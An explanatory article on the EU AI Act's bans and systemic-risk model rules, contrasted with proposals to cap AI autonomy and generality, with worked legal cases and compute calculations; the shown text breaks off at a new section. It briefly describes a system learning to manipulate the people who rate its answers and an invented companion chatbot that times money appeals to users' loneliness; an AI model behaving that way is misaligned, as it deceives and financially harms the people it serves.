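# The EU AI Act's bans and systemic-risk rules compared with limits on AI capability

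## What the AI Act and tool-only proposals each regulate

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions begin to apply in stages until August 2028. Most of its rules concern what people do with AI. For example, employers may not use software to read their staff's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and companies that sell software for sorting job applications will have to meet safety and documentation requirements. A smaller set of rules applies to companies that make large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, regardless of how customers use the models.

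Tool-only proposals restrict AI systems based on their properties. One advocate is Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. His program, Keep the Future Human, favors AI that remains a tool and opposes building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until people can guarantee that such systems are secure. It would rule out an AI scientist searching for cancer drugs as well as an AI trader if both had high levels of all three properties.

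The Act uses autonomy and generality to help determine which rules apply. Autonomy is part of its definition of an AI system, and generality is part of its definition of a general-purpose AI model. Neither is a ground for a ban, so the Act is not an early, milder version of the limits in tool-only proposals. A company may lawfully sell a highly autonomous and highly general system in the EU if it avoids the banned practices and meets the duties that apply to the system and its model.

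### The risk tiers and the separate track for models

The European Commission describes the Act on its overview page, *AI Act*, as a set of risk-based rules on "specific uses of AI", with four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, listed in Article 5. They include social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases and, since December 2026, certain systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent.

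High-risk systems, the tier below the bans, are lawful but must meet heavy requirements. A system can enter this tier through either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan. Annex I lists existing EU product safety laws, and an AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product under one of those laws, as in robot-assisted surgery. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, keep logs, control data quality and make human oversight possible.

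A lighter tier of rules requires transparency. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, an AI agent or an avatar, and deepfakes must be labelled, as the Commission explains in *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026). These duties can apply in addition to the high-risk ones. For example, a system that interviews and ranks job applicants would face both.

All other AI systems are free of obligations under the tiers. When the European Commission prepared its proposal for the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall in this group, according to its FAQ on the law. The estimate predates the spread of general-purpose chatbots, so it is a poor guide to today's market, but it shows that the drafters meant to exempt most AI systems from these obligations.

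Chapter V of the Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of systemic-risk models, the most capable class, must also address dangers of large-scale harm. These include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control, according to the Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Chapter V contains no list of forbidden models. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises compliance with these rules, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. The main exceptions, which the AI Office also supervises, are systems whose provider also made the underlying model and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines.

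### System, model, autonomy and generality

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. One example is a spam filter that learns patterns from emails people have marked as spam or not spam, then uses those patterns to sort new emails. A mail program that moves every message from one address into one folder is outside the definition, because a person wrote the whole rule. An AI system may continue learning after release, but the definition doesn't require it.

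Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without human direction, and the AI Act's definition of an AI system requires little of it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) describes a scale from fully manual systems to those that need no human involvement, and treats any "reasonable degree of independence" as enough. Even a system that waits for a person to type in each input qualifies, because it produces an output that nobody specified exactly. A spam filter and a program that works unattended for a week therefore both meet the autonomy requirement. Under the guidelines, a provider should consider higher autonomy when designing human oversight. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act, but the Act's definition refers only to "varying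 levels of autonomy" and sets no upper limit.

A model is a component of a system, as GPT-3.5 was of ChatGPT, the service with a text box through which people used it. Article 3 of the AI Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model", and the boundary between model and system is disputed. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Sun, Parker and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and collected definitions from regulators and standards bodies. They found the definitions of "model" sparse and often circular. They propose that a model is its architecture and trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while a system adds further components, including an interface.

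The distinction between a system and its model has practical consequences. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, and the service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the disclosures changed the system but may have left the data embedded in the model.

Generality is the range of distinct tasks a system can do. A general-purpose AI model must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be usable in many other products. A large language model that can translate, write code and summarize contracts is the standard example. A model that only forecasts the weather is probably too narrow, however good its forecasts.

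The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video, as CADE reports in *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. This threshold is only an indicator, so a model below it can still qualify and one above it may not, depending on how general the model is. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge complains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) that "significant generality" remains undefined. The provider of a borderline model therefore has to make a judgment that a regulator may later dispute.

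A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Here it measures the total amount of computation, not its speed. The most important threshold for systemic-risk models is 10^25 FLOP, above which the Act presumes that a model has the capabilities of the most advanced class. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to reach that total, while ten thousand such chips would take less than twelve days.

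An AI agent takes in information and acts on its surroundings, often over several steps. For example, an office assistant might read a mailbox, find a free hour and enter a meeting in the calendar. The Act does not define agents, but the European Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself usually an AI system. An agent's maker must therefore check the rules for both models and systems.

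Tool AI, which is also not a category in the Act, is AI kept narrow enough, weak enough or dependent enough on human direction to remain an instrument of its users. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins would qualify, even if no human could match its predictions, because it lacks generality and autonomy.

### Who has the duties, and from what moment

The provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses an AI system professionally. If a software firm sells a CV-sorting program to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. An applicant who polishes a CV at home with a chatbot is neither, because that use is personal.

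A company can be both provider and deployer, as when a bank builds and uses its own credit-scoring system. The roles are harder to assign when a company outsources development. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies as an open question how much control a customer must have over a commissioned system to count as its provider.

Most duties begin when a provider places a system or model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. A free release counts. If a laboratory finishes training a model in March and opens it to EU customers in September, it places the model on the market in September. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers outside the EU as well as those in it. For AI systems, duties can also begin with putting into service, which covers a company's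 first use of a system it built for itself.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. This is one of the sharpest differences from the tool-only approach, because Aguirre objects to building certain systems, whether or not the developer sells or releases them.

### Three possible triggers for a legal rule

A legislator who wants to restrict only some AI must choose what triggers the restriction. The three main triggers are how a system is used, how much computation went into training it, and what it can do.

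Under a use trigger, the same software can be legal in one setting and illegal in another. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except in systems intended for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission lists emotion recognition in other settings among the high-risk uses. Much of the evidence for a use trigger comes from the provider, since the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The rest comes from the deployer's conduct. This approach suits products with a definite job, but it suits general-purpose models rather badly, because their makers cannot list everything that customers will do with them.

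A compute trigger uses a number that developers can estimate before training starts and that stays the same whatever anyone later does with the model. Article 3 ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the 10^25 FLOP presumption is a simple way of guessing which models have them. However, two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ a good deal in ability.

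A capability trigger depends on what a system can do. Such a law might forbid any system able to carry out a wide range of expert tasks without supervision, even if its owner uses it only to plan deliveries. This trigger distinguishes tool-only proposals. It most closely matches their supporters' concerns, but it is also the hardest to apply, because someone must define the forbidden level of capability and then test whether a given system reaches it.

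The Act and the tool-only proposals each use more than one trigger for regulation. *Keep the Future Human* proposes hard caps on computing power, enforced through law and hardware, alongside strict liability for developers of highly autonomous, general and capable AI. Both approaches measure computation, but passing the Act's threshold leads to extra duties for the provider, while a developer who reached a cap would have to stop.

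The Act does take capability into account in some places. The European Commission notes that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it designates a systemic-risk model. Designation adds duties but does not prohibit the model. Capability also appears in the newest ban, which covers generating child sexual abuse material and intimate images without consent. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first amendment of the Act, includes a system's "capabilities" among the features that can make such output foreseeable. This is closer to a capability restriction than anything else in Article 5, but it concerns only one kind of output, and a provider can avoid the ban with adequate safeguards unless the system is intended to produce the forbidden material. Recital 12 of the official text, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adds that the ban should not stop providers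 from developing the technical ability to generate images, video or audio.

### When each part applies

The dates below follow Article 113 of the Act as amended, together with the Commission's announcements on enforcement.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definitions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement against model providers; transparency duties |
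| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices |

Older guides to the Act give 2 August 2026 as the start date for the rules on Annex III high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The Omnibus postponed both dates after delays in preparing the technical standards that providers need in order to comply. In December 2026, therefore, the bans, model duties and transparency duties apply, but the high-risk requirements won't apply to the seller of a CV-sorting program for another year.

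The bans apply to all AI systems, including those already on the market. The high-risk rules will generally apply to an existing system only if its design changes significantly after the new dates, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Providers that placed a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply.

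Providers of newer models had obligations from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate them, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained those powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

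## Testing whether a practice is banned

Each ban in Article 5 of the AI Act applies only to practices that meet all of its conditions. A practice that falls outside a ban may still count as high-risk or break another law. Since the 2026 amendment, the article has had ten lettered points, according to the legal reference page *Chapter II*. The Commission counts nine, treating the two newest as one.

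The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the fullest guide to the original eight bans, at more than 130 pages. It does not bind the courts, and its examples are only indicative. The Commission favors reading the bans narrowly, arguing that violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and lead to the highest fines.

Two invented cases show how the conditions work. The first is a companion chatbot app whose animated character talks with its user every day. The software has learned when each user feels loneliest. At those moments the character complains of being neglected and asks for a paid gift, and some users spend several hundred euros a month that they cannot afford.

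The second is a city that ranks housing benefit claimants by how likely they are to be cheating. It uses a simple statistical model, trained on past cases, that weighs a dozen facts about each claimant. These include declared income and earlier overpayments, but also late library books and whether the household has an internet connection. The city suspends payments to the people at the top of the list until an inspector has visited them.

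### Conditions common to the bans

Article 5 applies only to AI systems. The chatbot is clearly one, but the city's model is a less clear case. If officials had chosen the weight of each fact themselves, the ranking would be ordinary software, outside the Act. But the model derived the weights from past cases, which looks like the inference that the Act's definition of an AI system requires. The Commission's separate guidelines on that definition exclude some basic statistical methods, so the city could argue that its model is too simple to count. If it won, the ban on social scoring would not apply, although data protection and discrimination law still would. The analysis below assumes that the city loses this argument.

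Someone must also place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. For live identification by police, only use counts. The chatbot company places its app on the market by offering it in the EU, and the city puts its model into service by using a model it built itself. The European Commission gives a similar example of an authority that develops its own tool for predicting benefit fraud. "Use" is broad enough to include misuse, so an employer who uses software to read workers' emotions breaks the ban even if the seller's contract forbade that use.

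The Act does not cover systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also does not cover research and testing before release, so a laboratory may study manipulative techniques that it could not lawfully build into a product. It does cover real-world testing, so a city that tries out face recognition on volunteers during a carnival must follow the rules. The exemption for personal use does not extend to criminal activity, and open-source developers get no exemption from Article 5.

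General-purpose systems face the same bans as narrow ones. The European Commission expects providers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against prohibited behavior that they can reasonably foresee, and to forbid prohibited uses in their terms. OpenAI, for example, tells customers in *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* that it expects them to avoid the practices in Article 5.

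### Manipulation

The ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), has four further elements: a forbidden technique, a distortion of someone's behavior, significant harm, and a causal link between them.

The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A subliminal technique works below conscious awareness, for example by showing images in a video too briefly to notice. A manipulative technique typically exploits a bias or psychological weakness, and the target may be unable to resist it even when aware of it. A deceptive technique relies on false or misleading information, such as a synthetic voice that imitates a relative.

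The European Commission reads "purposefully" broadly, so the ban on manipulation can cover a system even if nobody intended it to manipulate people. A system can learn manipulative behavior from its training data, or from training in which people rate its answers and it gets high ratings by manipulating them. Incidental manipulation does not count if the company has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm. The Commission is similarly lenient about ordinary false answers from a chatbot if the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive settings such as health care.

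The companion chatbot meets this element. Its appeals work on a psychological weakness and arrive when that weakness is greatest. The company could not defend itself by showing that it had only set the software to increase sales and that the software produced the timing without being instructed to.

A technique distorts behavior if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. This condition is met if the technique has that effect or if someone deploys it with that objective. Authorities normally consider how the technique would affect an average member of the group that the system targets, a test borrowed from EU consumer law. Where a system tailors its manipulation to one person, they may consider the effect on that person instead.

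Persuasion remains lawful. The European Commission distinguishes it from manipulation mainly by openness, meaning that a persuader is honest about the aim and leaves the other person able to weigh the information. Consent can matter too, so a language course that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if learners know about them and freely agree. The chatbot's users know that gifts cost money, but they probably do not know that the software times its appeals for when they are least able to refuse. The company's own sales data would be good evidence of whether these appeals change users' decisions. They probably do if users buy far more after them than after a neutral offer of the same gift.

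The harm must be significant, and can be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission suggests considering its severity and duration, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and how small effects add up. Two of the Commission's examples resemble the chatbot. A companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behavior can cause significant harm, including suicidal behavior. The ban does not cover a companion whose human-like features merely make it more engaging, unless it is likely to cause serious harm or an unhealthy attachment.

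Whether the chatbot is banned will probably depend on whether the harm is significant. A user who falls into debt over several months has probably suffered significant harm, but one who buys a two-euro virtual hat has not, even if the sales pitch was unscrupulous.

Finally, there must be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behavior and from that behavior to the harm. The harm need not have happened yet if it is reasonably likely. Harm does not count if it comes from causes outside the system that the provider could not foresee or control, so the company would not be responsible for debts that a user ran up after losing a job. But the company processes the payments and can see who is spending heavily, which makes it hard to claim ignorance.

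The chatbot as described is therefore probably illegal. With a spending limit of ten euros a month, it probably would not be illegal, at least on financial grounds, even if the character's script were unchanged.

### Exploitation of vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. The tests for distortion, significant harm and the causal link are much the same as for manipulation, except that nobody has to show an appreciable impairment of informed choice. The ban rests on the assumption that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

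The European Commission's examples include a toy that gives children digital rewards for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and an algorithm that targets desperate people in poor districts with advertisements for predatory loans. A system that disadvantages poor people only because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them, but it may if the provider knows that it discriminates unlawfully and is likely to cause significant harm, and fails to correct it.

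Loneliness does not count as a social situation in this sense, because anyone can be lonely. The chatbot's ordinary adult users therefore have to rely on the ban on manipulation. If the company aimed the same appeals at teenagers, or at people it knew to be over-indebted, the ban on exploitation would apply instead. The threshold for significant harm would probably be lower for the teenagers. When both bans seem to fit, the Commission would choose based on whether the practice works on people in general or targets the vulnerable group.

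Now suppose the company replaces the chatbot with a much cruder program that can only choose among forty prewritten messages and has learned nothing except when to send them. This program is far less autonomous and general, but if it drives the same people into the same debts, the answer under Article 5 is the same. The answer also stays the same if the company adds the ability to write code, plan holidays and work unattended for days. More capable software may manipulate people more effectively, and providers of systemic-risk models must also manage the risk of manipulation, but Article 5 sets no level of ability at which a companion becomes illegal.

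### Social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) covers the scoring of people by public authorities and private companies alike. It has three elements beyond the common conditions.

First, the system must evaluate or classify people over a certain period of time, based on their social behavior or personal characteristics. A score can be a number, a label or a place in a ranking. The characteristics can be known, such as a person's age, or predicted, such as their reliability. The time requirement excludes a single rating based on one specific situation, although the European Commission warns against using it as a loophole. The city's ranking draws on years of payments, library loans and household records, so it meets this first condition.

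Second, the score must lead to detrimental or unfavorable treatment, or be capable of doing so. Treatment can be unfavorable without causing damage, as when someone is singled out for an extra inspection. The score need not be the only cause, but it must play a sufficiently important part in the decision. The city's claimants lose their payments, at least for a time, because of their place on the list. The inspector's visit does not change this, since the ranking has already determined whose payments are suspended.

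Third, the treatment must be wrong in at least one of two ways:

- It takes place in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data originated.
- It is unjustified, or disproportionate to the person's behavior or its gravity.

Library records have no apparent connection with entitlement to housing benefit, so the first ground for a ban applies. The same is true of internet connections, which the European Commission names as unrelated data in its example of a welfare agency that looks for fraud. The second ground probably applies as well, because losing rent money is a serious penalty for a trivial fault like returning a library book late. In another of the Commission's examples, a municipality withdraws benefits from residents it considers untrustworthy, partly because they returned library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day.

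Governments have run schemes of this kind. The European Commission cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority sorted parents into fraud categories. The Commission also gives a similar example in which an authority uses criteria such as low income and dual nationality, stops payments and demands money back, and families fall deep into debt. It also mentions a Polish system for profiling unemployed people, which the authorities abandoned after it was found unconstitutional.

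The city could probably make its ranking lawful without changing the kind of model it uses. It would have to drop the library and internet data, keep facts that bear on entitlement, such as income and past overpayments, and check claimants before suspending anyone's benefits. Verifying that benefits go to the right people is a legitimate aim. The system would then be high-risk, because it helps decide who receives essential public benefits. If an authority investigated, the city would have to show that its data were relevant and its treatment of claimants proportionate.

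A more advanced system would not by itself change the result. If the city bought an AI agent that read whole case files and scheduled the inspections itself, an investigator would still ask where the data came from and what happened to the claimants. Depending on the answers, the agent could be lawful where the old model was not, even though it would be much more autonomous and general.

### Biometric and policing bans

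Five bans concern faces, bodies and crime. Four of them deal with biometric data, which are measurements of a person's body or behavior.

| Practice | What the ban covers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Facial-image scraping | Building or expanding face recognition databases by untargeted collection from the internet or security cameras | None |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
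| Sensitive categorization | Using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data |
| Real-time identification | Identifying people live and at a distance in public places for law enforcement | Searches for certain victims and missing people; imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks; suspects of certain serious crimes |
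| Crime prediction | Assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime |

These bans depend heavily on the setting. For example, a call center is not allowed to use software to detect anger in its employees' voices, but it may be allowed to use the same software on callers. A provider of general-purpose software often cannot know which way a customer is using it. The European Commission therefore accepts that such a provider may have to rely mainly on instructions and contract terms, and act when it learns of misuse.

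The Act bans only the use of real-time identification, so a company may still sell a system for it in the EU. To use an exception, police need a national law that permits it and prior authorization from a judge or an independent authority. They must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system. Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs from some of the policing rules.

The ban on crime prediction covers only assessments of individuals based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. A police force may not pick out likely terrorists solely by age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. It may use software to predict which streets will have burglaries, because that does not assess an individual. If it then adds the crime rate of a man's street to a profile of him, it is assessing an individual. A system that also uses other information can fall outside the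 ban, but the European Commission says this information must be "real, substantial and meaningful". The ban could also apply to the city in the benefits example if it used profiles alone to predict criminal fraud, though not if it only looked for administrative irregularities.

Of the bans in Article 5, the one on crime prediction comes closest to depending on how much a human is involved in the decision. But adding a human reviewer is not enough to qualify for the exception. The reviewer's assessment must already be based on objective and verifiable facts that link the suspect to a crime, such as messages about buying weapons.

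### Sexual images and the step towards banning an ability

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also covered AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented (point (ba)), or child sexual abuse material (point (bb)).

The regulation's preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the lawmakers' reasons. It cites the widespread use of such systems since 2024, particularly "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The Commission's 2025 guidelines had already listed the generation of child abuse material as an example of harm under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. The new points remove the need to argue that generating such material falls under that ban, and they make providers' obligations clearer.

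A provider breaks the new bans if it supplies a system intended to produce the forbidden material. Even without that intention, it breaks them if the system's design or abilities make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so producing an image by accident is not a breach.

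An image generator sold for undressing people in photographs is illegal because of its purpose. A general art program that has no filters and will undress anyone on request is also illegal, even if its maker wanted to sell it to illustrators. Another program with the same underlying model is lawful if its maker has trained it to refuse such requests, checks the output and responds to reports of abuse, and if those measures work well enough.

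The second and third programs have the same underlying ability but differ in how well the provider controls it. The new rule therefore bans more than a purpose, but it does not ban the ability itself. A capability restriction would forbid all three programs.

The change is also smaller than it first appears, because the European Commission had already read the ban on manipulation in a similar way, and the 2026 text makes this kind of reasoning an explicit rule. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot meant to promote healthy habits pushes some users to exercise without rest or water. If the provider has not taken appropriate precautions, the ban applies despite the good intention.

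For providers of models that anyone can download, the rule could work much like a ban on an ability. Users can sometimes strip out a model's safeguards, and the regulation does not define the "significant technical modification" that would excuse the provider. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists cleaning the training data among the possible safeguards and states that the corrective measures expected of a provider depend partly on how it releases the system, including open-source release. If authorities decided that an hour of retraining was not significant, the provider of a downloadable model might have to make it unable to produce the material.

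The exceptions are narrow. Point (ba) does not cover cartoonish images, people who cannot be identified, or edits to an existing intimate image that do not make it more explicit, such as changing the background. Point (bb) does not prevent police from investigating crimes or testers from checking whether a system's safeguards work, where national law allows it.

### Fines and changes to the list

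A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million. In 2026 the European Union lowered the maximum fine for small mid-cap companies, the size class just above small and medium-sized firms, for lesser breaches of the Act but not for breaches of Article 5.

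The chatbot company would face these fines. If it had also built the general-purpose model behind the app, the AI Office would supervise it and could add daily penalties until it complied. The city would have to stop the practice but might pay no fine, because each member state decides whether and to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

Under Article 112, the Commission must assess every year whether the list of bans in Article 5 needs changing, but it cannot change the list on its own. It can amend only other parts of the Act, such as the high-risk uses in Annex III and the compute threshold for systemic-risk models, through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects. A new ban requires ordinary legislation, which the Commission proposes and both the Parliament and the Council must approve. The 2026 bans were passed this way.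 *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) dates the Council's approval to 29 June and the signing to 8 July. A ban on systems that are too autonomous or too general would need the same process.

### Objections to the bans

The requirement of significant harm leaves a good deal of manipulation outside Article 5. A chatbot could take two million euros by tricking a million people out of two euros each, without any of them losing much. Psychological harm is difficult to assess for a different reason, since it may build up slowly and is hard to measure. The European Commission acknowledges that EU consumer law does not require significant harm.

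Defenders of the threshold can reply that consumer law still applies to the two-euro trick, and that authorities consider scale and accumulation when judging whether harm is significant. Without a threshold, much ordinary advertising could be challenged and face the Act's highest fines. This reply is fair for commercial manipulation but weaker where nobody is selling anything, such as when a chatbot nudges people's political views, because consumer law does not cover such cases.

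Civil-liberties groups opposed the police exceptions and wanted a complete ban on live face recognition in public. They argue that once a city has installed the cameras and software, the temptation to widen their use will be strong, and that people may avoid protests if they think the police can identify them. The ban covers only live identification, so police can still search recorded footage under the high-risk rules. The Act also does not apply to systems that intelligence services use exclusively for national security.

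Supporters of the exceptions cite cases such as a child's kidnapping, where an hour's delay may matter. They also point out that the Act requires authorization, impact assessments and annual reports. These requirements do limit how the exceptions are used, but how much depends on national laws and on whether judges are willing to refuse requests.

The word "solely" in the ban on crime prediction is open to a similar objection. The European Commission allows a judge deciding on pre-trial detention to consult a risk tool trained on data about age group, income and social behavior. It reasons that the person is already accused of a serious crime and that the tool only assists the judge. This reading protects people under no suspicion, but it gives less protection to defendants, for whom a biased score may mean months in jail.

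*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5 about a year after the first bans took effect. It also described responsibility for enforcement as highly scattered, with several authorities in a single country sometimes enforcing different bans. The lack of announced actions is weak evidence that the bans have failed, because authorities had been able to enforce them for only about six months and some companies may have dropped doubtful products beforehand. But without such actions, the meaning of "significant harm" and "unrelated context" still depends mostly on the Commission's examples, which no court has to follow.

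## Deciding whether a model poses systemic risk

The bans in Article 5 apply to software however simple or advanced it is, but a model's capability matters much more under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, which determine whether it is a systemic-risk model. Only general-purpose models can be classified this way. A general-purpose model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. If a model does not qualify on that basis, the Commission can still designate it using the criteria in Annex XIII.

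Suppose a company has trained two language models on the same 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). One has 70 billion parameters and the other has 400 billion.

### Whether the model is general-purpose

The European Commission decided that it could not list the tasks a general-purpose model must be able to do. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore combine the 10^23 FLOP indicator with a test of outputs. The model must generate language, as text (including computer code) or speech, or turn text into images or video.

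The computation part of this criterion combines a model's number of parameters and the amount of data it learned from, both of which tend to make a model more versatile. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because that is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. The Commission's eight examples have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and took from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The consultation draft set the figure at 10^22, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Commission raised it after concluding that its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and nonprofits, which it did not regard as typical of the models the Act should cover.

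The output part is based on the idea that a model that generates language can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives such a broad range of abilities. Image and video generators are narrower, but the Commission includes them because they can produce almost any picture a user describes.

What a model can do overrides both parts of the criterion. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech meets the criterion because it produces text, but it is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe well. The same goes for a model that only generates songs from lyrics. A chess model trained with as much compute doesn't meet the criterion and isn't general-purpose either. The company's two language models are well above the compute figure and can do many kinds of work, so they qualify as general-purpose.

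Regulators could also test generality directly. Burden and colleagues (2025), whose proposal Sun and colleagues summarize, would judge a model by four groups of abilities: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. These tests would be closer to the Act's definition than a count of operations is. But every maker of a small model would have to run them to find out whether the law applied, whereas a developer can estimate computation in a few minutes. The Commission has said it may take benchmarks into account later.

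### Estimating the training computation

The second step is to decide whether the model has high-impact capabilities. Nobody can measure these before a model exists, so the decision depends mostly on *Article 51*, on the European Commission's site, under which a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them.

For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters to process every token, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

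C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training computation in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two are used to make a prediction and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

For the company's two models, the formula gives:

- 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the line
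- 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it

With 15 trillion tokens of training data, a model crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model would cross it with about 24 trillion tokens. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, a developer has to count only the active parameters, or the formula will overestimate the compute.

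A provider can also estimate compute from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, at an assumed half of peak speed, comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

A provider may use either method if it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore be slightly over the threshold.

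The formula covers only the main training run, but the threshold applies to cumulative computation. The European Commission wants providers to include all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Computation spent on | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data for training, including samples that the provider discards | Yes |
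| Training other models whose parameters the provider merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model from which this one learns | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during training | No |

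The rule on discarded samples can determine whether a model crosses the line. Suppose the company wants to improve its smaller model with 2 trillion tokens of practice problems written by the larger one. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating this data takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on it adds 8.4 × 10^23, which brings the smaller model's total to about 8.7 × 10^24, still below the line. But if the company keeps only the best tenth of what the larger model writes, it has to generate 20 trillion tokens. That requires 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough by itself to put the smaller model over the line.

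The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life. Training compute therefore still counts after the model goes on sale, and later training can push the model over the compute threshold.

Different rules apply when somebody else modifies the model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the modifier generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. For the company's larger model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modifier can neither find out nor estimate its training computation, the cutoff is instead a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A bank that fine-tunes the larger model on its own documents will use far less computation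 than either amount.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

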